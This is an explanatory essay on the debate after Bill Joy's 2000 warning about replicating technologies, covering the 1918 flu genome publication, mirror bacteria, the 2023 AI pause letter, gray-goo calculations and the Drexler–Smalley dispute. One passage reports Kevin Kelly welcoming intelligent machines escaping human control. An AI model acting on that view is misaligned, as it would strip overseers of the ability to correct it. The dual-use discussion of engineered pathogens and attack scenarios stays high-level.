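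Kurzweil wrote that a broadcast architecture was impossible in biology, and counted this as one way nanotechnology could be safer. Freitas and Merkle, however, say that living cells already use one. DNA in the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. Kurzweil is still right about the cell as a whole, because it carries its own central computer and can therefore reproduce on its own. Merkle's design is safe only when the computer stays outside the replicators and under human control.

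The design also shares a weakness with the cell. A virus reproduces by giving the cell's ribosomes its own instructions, and someone who imitated the broadcast might take over the constructors in a similar way. The guidelines recommend encrypting the instructions, which would make this harder. Kurzweil hoped that nanotechnology would eventually replace the DNA in living cells and bring them under the same kind of control, but that would not control pathogens that still carried their own genes.

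All these measures work better against accidents than against attacks. Jacobstein admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most of them. His version of the guidelines consists of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He is encouraged by the rules that the US National Institutes of Health introduced for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their experiments for review, and the institutes gradually relaxed the rules. This is good evidence that careful scientists will follow sensible rules, but little evidence of how the people who worried Joy would behave.

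Jacobstein also argues that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that replicate on their own. If he is right, such machines are an ideal case for fine-grained relinquishment, because engineers would lose almost nothing by giving them up. Relinquishment is harder to apply in biology, because replicators that need no outside instructions are already widespread in nature.

### What computer viruses can't show

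Kurzweil took comfort from computer viruses, which had done little damage compared with the benefits of computers. But biological viruses differ from them, both because living people have no backups and because defences take longer to arrive. Programmers can send a software repair through the same networks that carry the virus, at about the same speed. A new vaccine takes much longer to reach everyone, because people have to test it, manufacture it and give it to one person after another. If the number of cases doubles every four days, a forty-day delay multiplies it by about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

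People would surely respond more intensely to a lethal replicator than to a computer virus, as Kurzweil expected, but effort can't always make up for lost time. Jacobstein, who also compares malicious replicators with computer viruses, expects attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other like predators and prey. The defenders would then sometimes fall behind, which computer users can survive but people facing a lethal replicator might not.

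Kurzweil's low estimate of the damage is also an average over a period without a catastrophe. That's a fair way to judge a frequent nuisance that never does much harm, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the risk of a rare event that could kill most of humanity. Until one happens, the record looks just as good whether the risk is large or small.

### More, Dertouzos and McGinnis

Max More, a philosopher who wanted technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, answered Joy on 7 May 2000 in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and accused Joy of ignoring years of earlier work. More also misread Joy's account, thinking Joy had overheard Kurzweil talking to Moravec, when it was Searle.

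More thought giving up dangerous research was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping every company and hidden group from working on the new technologies. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the power with the hateful and authoritarian. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and build defences first. He accepted fine-grained restrictions for people willing to follow them, but expected less careful developers to ignore even those.

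Joy could reply that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had partly succeeded, since most countries still didn't have them. He could also question whether open societies would stay ahead. Max More assumed that their discoveries would protect them, but openness makes those discoveries available to attackers too, and an attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders have missed. More also dismissed the danger of genetic engineering as insignificant compared with the dangers of nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence. Kurzweil and Joy both thought genetic engineering was the nearest danger, and it is also the field where open publication could help an attacker soonest.

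More's ethical argument is harder for Joy to answer. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might prevent an infinite loss. More argued that relinquishment is likewise a sensible bet only if it requires little sacrifice and is likely to work. In his view, it had almost no chance of working and would condemn billions of people to diseases that the new technologies might cure. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people accept only because it happens to them one at a time.

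But extinction differs from individual deaths because it also prevents future generations from existing. More went further, writing that mere survival wasn't enough, so relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved humanity's odds. People may take that view of their own lives, but here everyone else would share the risk, as with Kurzweil's gamble on expanding the mind.

Dertouzos opposed relinquishment because he thought people were bad at judging technology. In the column excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. If people couldn't answer that after decades of driving, he argued, they could hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. He wanted to wait until the dangers were supported by more than imagination.

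Waiting to see what harm a technology does is sensible when people can correct their mistakes. Cars kill a great many people, but no single accident can kill everyone, so society can learn from accidents and improve the roads. Joy was worried about accidents that might leave nobody to learn from them. Ignorance about the future is also no more a reason to go ahead than to stop, because if we can't judge a technology in advance, we can't know that it's safe enough to develop.

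In the exchange that Kurzweil and Dertouzos later published, Dertouzos added that the ratio of good to evil uses of technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays roughly constant. Even if that's true, the same small share of malicious people can do far more damage with more powerful weapons. Dertouzos accepted Kurzweil's list of safeguards but considered them partial remedies, and thought people should also draw on their feelings and their faith. Joy had made a similar appeal when he turned to the Dalai Lama, but it led him to the opposite conclusion about research.

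In *Accelerating AI*, published ten years after Joy's essay, McGinnis (2010) applied the argument about irresponsible rivals to governments. He wrote that artificial intelligence had become so central to military power that relinquishing it would empower "the worst nations on earth". He therefore wanted the American government to support "friendly AI", AI that would not endanger people. He also argued that AI could help analyse the risks of other technologies, including nanotechnology and biotechnology, so holding it back would also reduce safety.

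This is a serious problem for Joy's precedent. The United States could give up biological weapons without much military loss because it had other ways to deter an attack. A government that thinks AI will decide wars has far more to lose by stopping alone. Joy could answer that he wanted an agreement with inspections, which would bind the worst nations too, but that again depends on effective verification. He could also say that winning the race helps a country only if it can control what it builds, so McGinnis's case depends on friendly AI being possible in time.

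### The 1918 flu genome

Kurzweil and Joy did agree in October 2005 that publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus was a mistake. American scientists had spent a decade reconstructing the virus, which killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and the government had put its complete genome in a public database. On 9 October, KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) quoted Kurzweil calling for the data to be removed immediately. Eight days later, Boing Boing (2005) reproduced part of an article that he and Joy had written for *The New York Times*, in which they called the publication "extremely foolish".

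Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, argued that the virus's genome was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb. Building a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, while making the virus requires no such rare material. A bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, but a contagious virus might kill tens of millions or more. They conceded that making the virus from scratch would be difficult. They suggested that scientists publish their most useful findings without the full genome and share the rest only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances. They also wanted international agreements on such publications and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

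The scientists who defended publication also had a strong case. Fauci and Gerberding (2005), in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, spoke for two of the main government health agencies. By then, a bird flu in Asia had infected at least 116 people and killed 60 of them, though it did not yet pass easily from person to person. The 1918 research could help scientists recognise changes that might allow it to spread more easily between people, and could lead to new drugs and vaccines. Fauci and Gerberding said that anyone with the will and means could already use the techniques, and that a worldwide ban on such research would be "impossible and counterproductive". They thought the benefits were certain and far outweighed the "theoretical" risks.

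They also relied on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new government advisory committee that had unanimously endorsed publication. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted on the board's review at the last minute. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, maintained that the journal could and would have published the paper whatever the board decided, because government policy allowed publication of any unclassified research. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* reports that the authors and editors had also weighed the matter themselves and thought the benefits far exceeded the risks. But they were judging a paper they wanted to publish, and the board had no power to stop it.

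Fauci and Gerberding didn't really answer the proposal to share the genome only with approved researchers. They argued against banning the research or suppressing its results, while Kurzweil and Joy wanted the research to benefit defence without giving everyone the full recipe. Restricted access would have slowed some useful work, and the complete genome might have leaked anyway. But it could have been lifted later if it proved unnecessary, and publication can't be undone, as Kurzweil and Joy admitted when they compared their request to getting horses back into the barn. No attack with the virus is known to have occurred in the following two decades, which is reassuring but weak evidence, since such an attack was always likely to be rare.

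The same board was less certain the next time. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that in 2011 it considered bird flu experiments by two university teams. The board first asked them to hold back publication and remove details of their methods, then reversed its decision six months later. Governments had thus begun to consider limits on dangerous knowledge, but only after the experiments were finished, when the only remaining choice was how widely to share the results.

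In the 2005 article, each man moved toward the other's position. Kurzweil's examples in 2000 were limits on physical devices, but now he wanted to restrict information. Joy had written in 2000 that shields were either too late or too dangerous, but now he wanted a huge programme to build them. Joy's change makes sense for viruses, since vaccines have long worked without attacking the biosphere, but it means his original dismissal of defences was too broad.

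Joy then put money into the idea through Kleiner Perkins, the venture-capital firm he had joined as a partner in 2005. In early 2006 the firm set up a $200 million fund for companies working on pandemics and biodefence. Joy also stayed involved with the nanotechnology guidelines, and Jacobstein lists both him and Kurzweil among those who commented on a later version. This practical work on safeguards, done partly for profit, looks more like Kurzweil's programme than the relinquishment Joy had proposed in *Wired*.

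### Mirror bacteria and the AI pause

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, proposed in the journal *Science* that nobody should create them. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and nearly all life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and that natural predators might not keep it in check. They thought building one would take at least another decade.

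Giving up mirror bacteria would be relinquishment in Joy's sense, because scientists would abandon a line of research before anyone has been harmed. But the proposal is limited to mirror bacteria and would allow other biological research, including work on mirror-image molecules that might make useful drugs. Unlike the technologies Joy wanted to give up, mirror bacteria don't support a large industry, so few people would lose money. The scientists went further than the Foresight guidelines in one respect, by opposing the creation of the organisms even with built-in safeguards. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed how close to a complete mirror cell their work should be allowed to come. This is again the problem of small, sensible steps, but it's much easier to deal with here because everyone can see which step would be the last.

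The problem is harder with artificial intelligence, because it already has enormous commercial value. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Kurzweil didn't sign it. He thought the criterion was too vague, and that those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that refused. He also pointed to the benefits of AI in medicine, education and energy, and said that narrower measures could address the signatories' concerns. He had made largely the same argument in his reply to Joy in 2000.

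The letter asked for less than Joy had, since its signatories wanted a six-month pause and expected development to continue afterwards under better rules. A pause would also be easier to verify than a ban on the technologies Joy feared most, which he thought would need no large facilities. Training the most powerful AI systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips and large amounts of electricity, so inspectors would at least know where to look. But once a system has been trained, anyone who obtains its files can copy it for much less than it cost to build. A pause is therefore most useful before training begins, when people know least about how dangerous the finished system will be.

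## Could self-replicating machines consume the biosphere?

The fear that a self-replicating nanomachine might escape and consume the biosphere comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Joy reread in 1999. Nanotechnologists named the scenario "gray goo". Kurzweil and Joy both believed that someone could eventually build such a machine, but neither worked out how fast it could spread or what would stop it.

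### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler's assembler resembles an industrial robot arm shrunk to molecular size and directed by a computer. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he estimated that the parts of a flexible replicator would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. If the replicator placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly as fast as a bacterium.

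Ten hours contain 36 of these periods, so if every copy keeps copying, one machine becomes 2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736, or about 68.7 billion. A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the whole population would weigh only 1.4 milligrams and still be hard to see. At the same rate, the machines would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38.

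Drexler knew that machines fed from a bottle of chemicals would stop multiplying when it ran dry, but he worried about replicators that could feed outside it. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria", he wrote, might spread like blowing pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. They needn't be gray or gooey. The term "gray goo" was meant to suggest that something able to wipe out life could still be less interesting than crabgrass. Joy quoted the passage in *Wired* and added that such an ending could come from a simple laboratory accident.

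### What doubling leaves out

In the month Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate the limits on self-replicating machines consuming the biosphere. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) used "ecophagy" to mean the eating of an environment and cited Joy's essay as one reason for the study.

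His starting assumptions were more pessimistic than Drexler's. He thought the simplest replicator able to use natural material might have only 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. He estimated the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, about 23 per cent of it carbon. Machines built mostly of diamond-like carbon could therefore turn at most about that share of living matter into copies of themselves, leaving the rest as sludge. A single machine would reach that total after 109 doublings, which would take about three hours at 100 seconds each.

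The machines would also have to travel. Freitas assumed that they drift on the wind at about 10 metres per second, so they would need nearly a month to cover the globe from a single release point. An attacker could shorten this to about three days with a hundred evenly spaced release points, or to 40 minutes with a million.

A shortage of raw materials would slow the machines further. The diamond-like designs of the time contained between 4 and 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but the human body, which Freitas used to represent living matter, contains only 0.2 per cent. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. But a careful designer would probably choose other elements, so this too is mainly a protection against badly designed machines. Rock contains almost no usable energy, whereas living things provide both carbon and fuel, which is why Freitas thought a replicator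 would use them as raw material.

### Speed makes heat

Freitas found a firmer limit in waste heat. Breaking and remaking chemical bonds releases energy, about 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished product by an estimate he took from Drexler. The faster the machines work, the more heat they release each second, and the hotter the Earth must become to radiate it into space. Above 100°C water boils, and at higher temperatures the biomass they consume chars or burns.

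The table gives his figures for the last doubling, when the machines would do about half of their work. His simplified Earth has no greenhouse effect and a mean temperature of about 8°C before the machines start.

| Mean surface temperature | Shortest last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Shortest last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
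| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 46 days | 67 minutes |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The first row is the source of his best-known result, that ecophagy slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take about 20 months. He thought that much warming was close to the threshold for immediate detection. The machines would also be detectable well before they had consumed the biosphere. If they kept the Earth at 27°C, heat would begin to limit their replication when they had converted only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

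Twenty months looks too long by Freitas's own figures. The table implies about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter. But the 100 megajoules applies to each kilogram of finished machine, and the machines would weigh less than a quarter as much as the living matter. This reduces the heat to about 1.2 × 10²³ joules. An Earth 4°C warmer radiates roughly 10¹⁶ watts more, so it could shed that heat in 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or between four and five months, which is still far longer than three hours.

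The last column of the table shows a more serious problem for Freitas's limit. Drexler thought that very careful chemistry might in theory waste only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of the usual amount, in which case heat would give almost no protection. Freitas replied that nobody had a design nearly that efficient, and that machines able to digest every kind of living tissue were likely to be wasteful. Photosynthesis, after billions of years of evolution, takes about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. Freitas's limit is therefore a good guide to early machines, though not a law of physics.

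### Dust, defenders and a moratorium

Freitas also considered "gray dust", replicators that would float in the air and build copies of themselves from atmospheric gases instead of living things. The dust would get its energy from sunlight, so it wouldn't produce the same warning heat. By his estimate, it could block out the sun in two days. Existing instruments would detect it when it had blocked about 1 per cent of the light, three and a half hours before the sky went dark.

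He proposed a fleet of machines carrying an extremely fine net, which would sink through the atmosphere and filter out the dust. One sweep would take about 24 hours, much longer than the warning time. He argued that the defenders could still catch up, because the dust could no longer multiply exponentially once it began to block its own sunlight. But they would need to build about 88,000 tonnes of defensive nanomachines and distribute them to a million sites beforehand.

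Nearly all of Freitas's reassurance depends on this kind of preparation. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario early enough for a defence, but the defenders he described use nanotechnology as advanced as the attackers'. If the first dangerous replicator arrived before those defenders existed, people would have months of warning but no defenders to use against it. Freitas and Merkle later acknowledged that effective countermeasures would take significant effort to develop. They also record that in late 2000 Joy objected to Freitas's idea of a shield, as he had to Drexler's.

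Freitas partly agreed with Joy on policy, although critics of relinquishment could use his calculations against Joy. He called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in nonbiological hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and replicate on their own. Software simulations could continue, and existing rules already covered biological experiments. He also wanted continuous satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on defences. The moratorium is a clear example of what Kurzweil would soon call fine-grained relinquishment.

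Some enthusiasts thought the paper settled less than it seemed to. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply posted to an email list in 2000, argued that nations would first use nanotechnology to make better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons, and would have to survive that arms race before anyone could destroy the biosphere with replicators. This is a good objection, because a calculation about replicators can't show that the period before they exist would be safe.

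### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

All these calculations depend on assemblers being possible. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought they were not. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (*Scientific American*, September 2001), he asked how soon such robots would arrive and answered "never".

In extracts that Finney (2001) posted to an email list, Smalley argued that a robot adding one atom would also have to control the neighbouring atoms, because a bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby as well as the two it joins. Each atom would need a separate arm. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so they can't all fit in the space where the reaction takes place, which is about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky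 fingers" problem, in which an atom sticks to the arm that carries it and often can't be released in the right place.

Drexler and seven co-authors, among them Freitas, Merkle and Jacobstein, published a rebuttal that year. In an open letter to Smalley, which the Foresight Institute posted in 2003, Drexler answered that assemblers have no such fingers. They would hold whole reactive molecules in position, and the bonds within each molecule would keep its atoms in place. Ribosomes already make precise structures without a finger for every atom.

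This is a good answer to the argument Smalley made in 2001. Experiments had also weakened the claim about sticky fingers. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee, then at Cornell University, used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a single carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom. But making one bond near absolute zero does not show that a machine could make millions of bonds without a mistake.

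Smalley made a better argument in his exchange of letters with Drexler, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. If the assembler uses something like an enzyme, he asked, where does it get the enzymes, and how does it detect damaged ones? Known enzymes work in water, and living things that rely on them can't make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. A dry machine would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

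Drexler replied that he was proposing factories with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, but "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Machinery in the factories would bring the right molecules together at the right angle and keep the wrong ones apart, so solvents and enzymes would be unnecessary. He claimed that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If one set of reactants gave the wrong product, engineers could choose another.

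Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. Atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and a simple push gives too little control over that path. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work. Drexler said that his analysis had survived ten years of scrutiny, but few chemists had tried to confirm or refute it, so its survival is weaker support than a working example would be.

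Neither Drexler nor Smalley proved his case. Smalley showed that Drexler still had much of the chemistry to demonstrate, but not that it was impossible. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions molecular manufacturing systems could carry out, or how fast and accurately they would work.

Freitas and Merkle point out that Smalley's objections concern mechanical chemistry, not replication. He accepted that a replicator might work if it used water and enzymes, which would make it something like a bacterium. His objections, if correct, would therefore rule out a diamond machine consuming the biosphere, but not an engineered microbe doing so.

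The quarrel was also about public fear. Smalley ended by telling Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Nearly half of the essays Smalley read from those Houston students had written for him about nanotechnology assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. Drexler thought false reassurance was more dangerous, because it would discourage research that democracies needed to do before their rivals. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, agreed that Smalley's denial would backfire. He expected molecular assembly to be helping people overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

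### Factories that stay where they are

Drexler himself had begun to abandon the free-living replicator. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Drexler (2004) summarised its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that machines that don't replicate themselves can manufacture things more simply and efficiently.

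A self-replicating machine in the wild would have to find food and break it down, generate its own power, survive the weather, and carry its own plans and a complete set of tools. A factory fixed to a bench needs almost none of this, because its operators supply purified chemicals, electricity and instructions. It can still make the parts for a second factory, so the number of factories can double as long as people keep supplying them. A manufacturer would therefore have no commercial reason to add the equipment a machine needs to operate in the wild.

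Phoenix and Drexler also argued that natural chemicals are too varied for a replicator to consume everything. The University of Toronto Magazine illustrated the point with the difference between a dandelion and a lion. But a replicator could do serious harm without consuming everything. Freitas had thought the highest near-term risk might come from a simple machine that consumed one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the asphalt and tyre rubber that cover the world's roads.

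The factory design carries a different danger, because a country whose factories can build more factories could also build weapons extremely quickly. The reply to Freitas had described the arms race that could result. Phoenix and Drexler did not claim that runaway replicators were physically impossible, but they thought gray goo was drawing attention away from more serious problems.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering were more sceptical in a July 2004 report commissioned by the British government. They found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating mechanical nanomachines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry. These findings were good reason to worry first about things that already existed, such as manufactured nanoparticles, which might be toxic, but they are weaker evidence of what a determined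 group might manage several decades later.

### Molecular machines since then

Chemists have built real molecular machines. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecules with controllable moving parts, including a rotating motor. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. It is smaller than a ribosome and does a similar job, but it works far more slowly and can use each track only once, because it removes the amino acids that set the order.

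The closest approach to a replicating assembler uses DNA. Strands with matching sequences stick together, so researchers can design a set of strands that folds itself into almost any small shape. In 2023 Feng Zhou, Paul Chaikin and colleagues at New York University described DNA robots about 100 nanometres across that can copy themselves by gripping DNA parts, folding them into position and joining them under ultraviolet light. In January 2025 Laura Na Liu's group at the University of Stuttgart reported DNA structures that change shape on a signal, deform the membranes of artificial cells and open channels in them.

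None of these could survive outside a laboratory. The New York robots copy themselves only when researchers supply ready-made parts in salt water and run the right cycle of heat and light. They can't make the parts or gather energy, and they build only with DNA. A gray goo machine would have to make its own parts, gather energy and copy itself without help, using whatever it came across. As of late 2026, nobody is known to have built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that gathers its own materials, so Joy's guess of twenty years was too short.

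Progress has come mostly from the wet chemistry that Smalley thought was the only workable kind. This also fits Drexler's 1981 proposal that engineers begin with proteins and work towards harder materials. Protein design has advanced quickly. In February 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported working enzymes it had designed from scratch with the help of AI. But engineers have not yet taken the later steps, from soft molecules in water to dry factories that build with diamond.

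### Accident or attack

Most of the arguments against gray goo are about accidents. Freitas thought a machine able to eat the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to build and was highly unlikely to arise by chance. Phoenix and Drexler showed why an ordinary manufacturer wouldn't want one. The Foresight guidelines and the broadcast architecture would keep a factory's machines from surviving if they escaped. Together, these arguments and safeguards make Joy's "simple laboratory accident" very improbable, since someone would have to add the dangerous abilities on purpose.

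An attacker would have the motive that manufacturers lack. Freitas described malicious replicators that would first multiply as quietly as possible, then stop copying themselves and begin to destroy. He calculated that about 40 grams of such machines inside a person could kill them in one second, while a milligram would take about 60 years. Defence therefore depends on finding the machines while they are few. He imagined 100 billion monitoring machines in every human body, checking each cell once a day, and 10²¹ more to visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year.

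But an attacker would still have to solve the chemistry problems that Smalley and Drexler argued about, so for now pathogens remain the nearer danger. If assemblers do become common, the arguments about accidents will offer little reassurance about people who want to cause the disaster.

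## How did critics and the public respond to Joy?

Joy's essay reached readers by the middle of March 2000, and replies appeared within days. The science-fiction writer Robert Sawyer answered it in Toronto's *Globe and Mail* on 16 March, as he recalls in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015). Two weeks later, Joy defended his argument on a panel at Stanford University with Kurzweil and Moravec.

### Stanford, 1 April 2000

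Hofstadter called his symposium "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Besides Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec, he invited the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly and the astronomer Frank Drake, who searches for signals from other civilisations. The last two speakers, John Holland and John Koza, had pioneered computer programs that evolve by trial and selection. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's account from four days later, reports a crowd of 700 to 800. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* describes a second full room where people who couldn't get into the hall watched by video.

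Kurzweil spoke first and argued, much as in his book, that faster computers would lead to intelligent machines. According to Slashdot, Joy then said he was worried because he believed such forecasts. He granted that free information was very valuable, but quoted a Roman maxim that always applying a just law rigidly would be the greatest injustice. He wanted to "avoid the democratization of evil". Slashdot's writer found him extremely compelling but couldn't tell what form the restraint would take. Another attendee remembered Joy putting the risk of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent, which fits both Leslie's estimate and Kurzweil's.

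Moravec accepted Joy's premise that small groups could develop the new technologies without special materials, but argued that this left practically no chance of stopping them. He compared the technologies to dynamite. Knowledge of how to make it passes from person to person, and some people have misused it, but society has learned to contain the damage. He expected that an engineered disease would do considerable harm at first, and that a thousand times as many people as had made it would then respond. But the comparison leaves out Joy's greatest worry, which was that the new technologies, unlike dynamite, could keep spreading after someone released them.

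Merkle also opposed relinquishment. According to Craig Kaplan's notes, printed in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), he gave three reasons: without research nobody would understand the dangers, bad people would get the technology anyway, and technology can save lives. Merkle wanted to know whether nanotechnology would favour attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles did. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favour, and Merkle said he wasn't sure.

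Joy then put the question about nanotechnology to the audience. A commenter on Slashdot's summary estimated that half the hall raised their hands for attackers and a third for defenders. But when Merkle asked who thought the question needed more study, over two thirds raised their hands. If nobody voted for both sides, at least half the hall had picked one and still wanted more research. The result suited Merkle, since Joy wanted to stop much of the research that would settle the question.

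Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*, went through the symposium's title word by word and answered "no way". He argued that new species rarely replace old ones. Most fit in among existing species, and extinctions generally come from comets or internal troubles. This challenges Moravec's story of the marsupials, though it shows only that replacement is rare. Kelly expected millions of kinds of machine intelligence, each good at something different. He pointed out that nobody in the room felt threatened by his pocket calculator, though it was already better at arithmetic than all of them.

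Kelly agreed with Joy that such machines would escape human control, but he welcomed the loss of control. He said that parents train their children and then let them go, and that people should likewise train technology to be "a good citizen". In a later version of the talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* on The Technium, he added that robots would need values to make responsible decisions. But parents can let a child go because one child's mistakes don't threaten the species.

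### A panel without sceptics

None of the speakers argued that machine intelligence was impossible. Slashdot reports that Hofstadter admitted choosing a panel with no "serious naysayers". Attendees disagreed about whom he had left out. One thought he meant opponents of technology, whom Joy had to represent alone. Another thought he meant people who believe that intelligence requires a biological brain. Ceptual Institute supports the second account, saying Hofstadter didn't want a debate about whether machines could be conscious.

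Of the panellists, Holland came closest to being a sceptic. He doubted the timetable, saying that progress in software had not followed Moore's law and that predictions thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them. But he shared Joy's main concern. According to Kaplan's notes, he said the most important thing was to avoid mistakes people couldn't recover from, and he recommended regulatory bodies like those that dealt with the dangers of nuclear weapons.

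Koza put the brain's power at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure. But his experiments suggested that intelligence still takes substantial computing. His evolving programs began to produce results comparable to human work only when they had used as much computing as a whole brain does in one to three seconds.

The eyewitnesses differ most about how the audience treated Joy. Jeff Davis wrote on the Extropians email list that people forgot Joy's message the instant he finished speaking, and that Joy sat on the platform "in something of a funk". Spike Jones, on the same list, thought Joy did an "admirable job" before a hostile audience and might have convinced more people if he had published the talk instead of the essay. Ceptual Institute described a mock press release in which Kurzweil had Joy giving up all work on software and hardware, which made everyone laugh except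 Joy. About half an hour later, by this account, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything without limit was probably naive, and afterwards admirers surrounded Joy in the hallway for most of an hour.

The reports are less reliable on details. In Slashdot's version, Holland asked Joy how much operating systems had improved in thirty years, and Joy replied that their function was fixed. Davis says that Hofstadter asked the question, and that Joy called newer systems, roughly, a "bigger pile of the same crap." The reports also disagree about what Moravec said. Ceptual Institute has him saying that computers ran 10 million instructions a second and needed 1,000 million to match living things, but a transcript shows he said that they had already reached 1,000 million, which he thought was about equal to a guppy.

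### Eighty-five letters

*Wired* gave about ten pages of its July issue to letters about the essay. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post on the Extropians list, counts 85 writers. Its author had expected readers to attack Joy and was disappointed that most were favourable. The letters aren't a reliable measure of readers' opinions, though, because the magazine chose which ones to print and had an interest in presenting its cover story as important.

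Much of the praise for Joy in Wired's *Rants & Raves* was for raising the subject rather than for proposing relinquishment. Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, said only that people might need to spend more time thinking about the issues. The novelist Bruce Sterling compared Joy with Oppenheimer and approved of Joy having "the moral crisis first", before anyone had built the weapon. Mel Schwartz, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought the problems were probably closer than most people imagined and called for a wide discussion. Charles Hoffacker, an Episcopal priest in Michigan, was one of the few writers who clearly endorsed relinquishment. He thought humanity's survival was worth more than added technological power.

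Several critics doubted that anyone could enforce the relinquishment Joy proposed. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected no agreement to give up advanced technology without a disaster first. He thought any serious delay would therefore require a global totalitarian system. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, thought a police state that hunted for forbidden research would be about as effective as the war on drugs. Others questioned Joy's forecast. Jim Davies, a graduate student in robotics, wrote that much advanced AI research didn't use the full power of existing computers, because the bottleneck was understanding intelligence.

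Vinge also responded, and he liked Kurzweil's idea of asking how broadly to relinquish technology. He added that a ban is probably bad if enforcing it requires the technology it forbids. For example, if only nanomachines can find illegal nanomachines, inspectors must keep the technology that everyone else has given up. Humanity as a whole would not have relinquished it, and the inspectors would have a monopoly on it. Joy's plan partly passes this test, because inspectors can visit a laboratory or search its records without advanced nanotechnology. But the plan would fail if the forbidden machines became too small and too widely scattered to find without nanotechnology.

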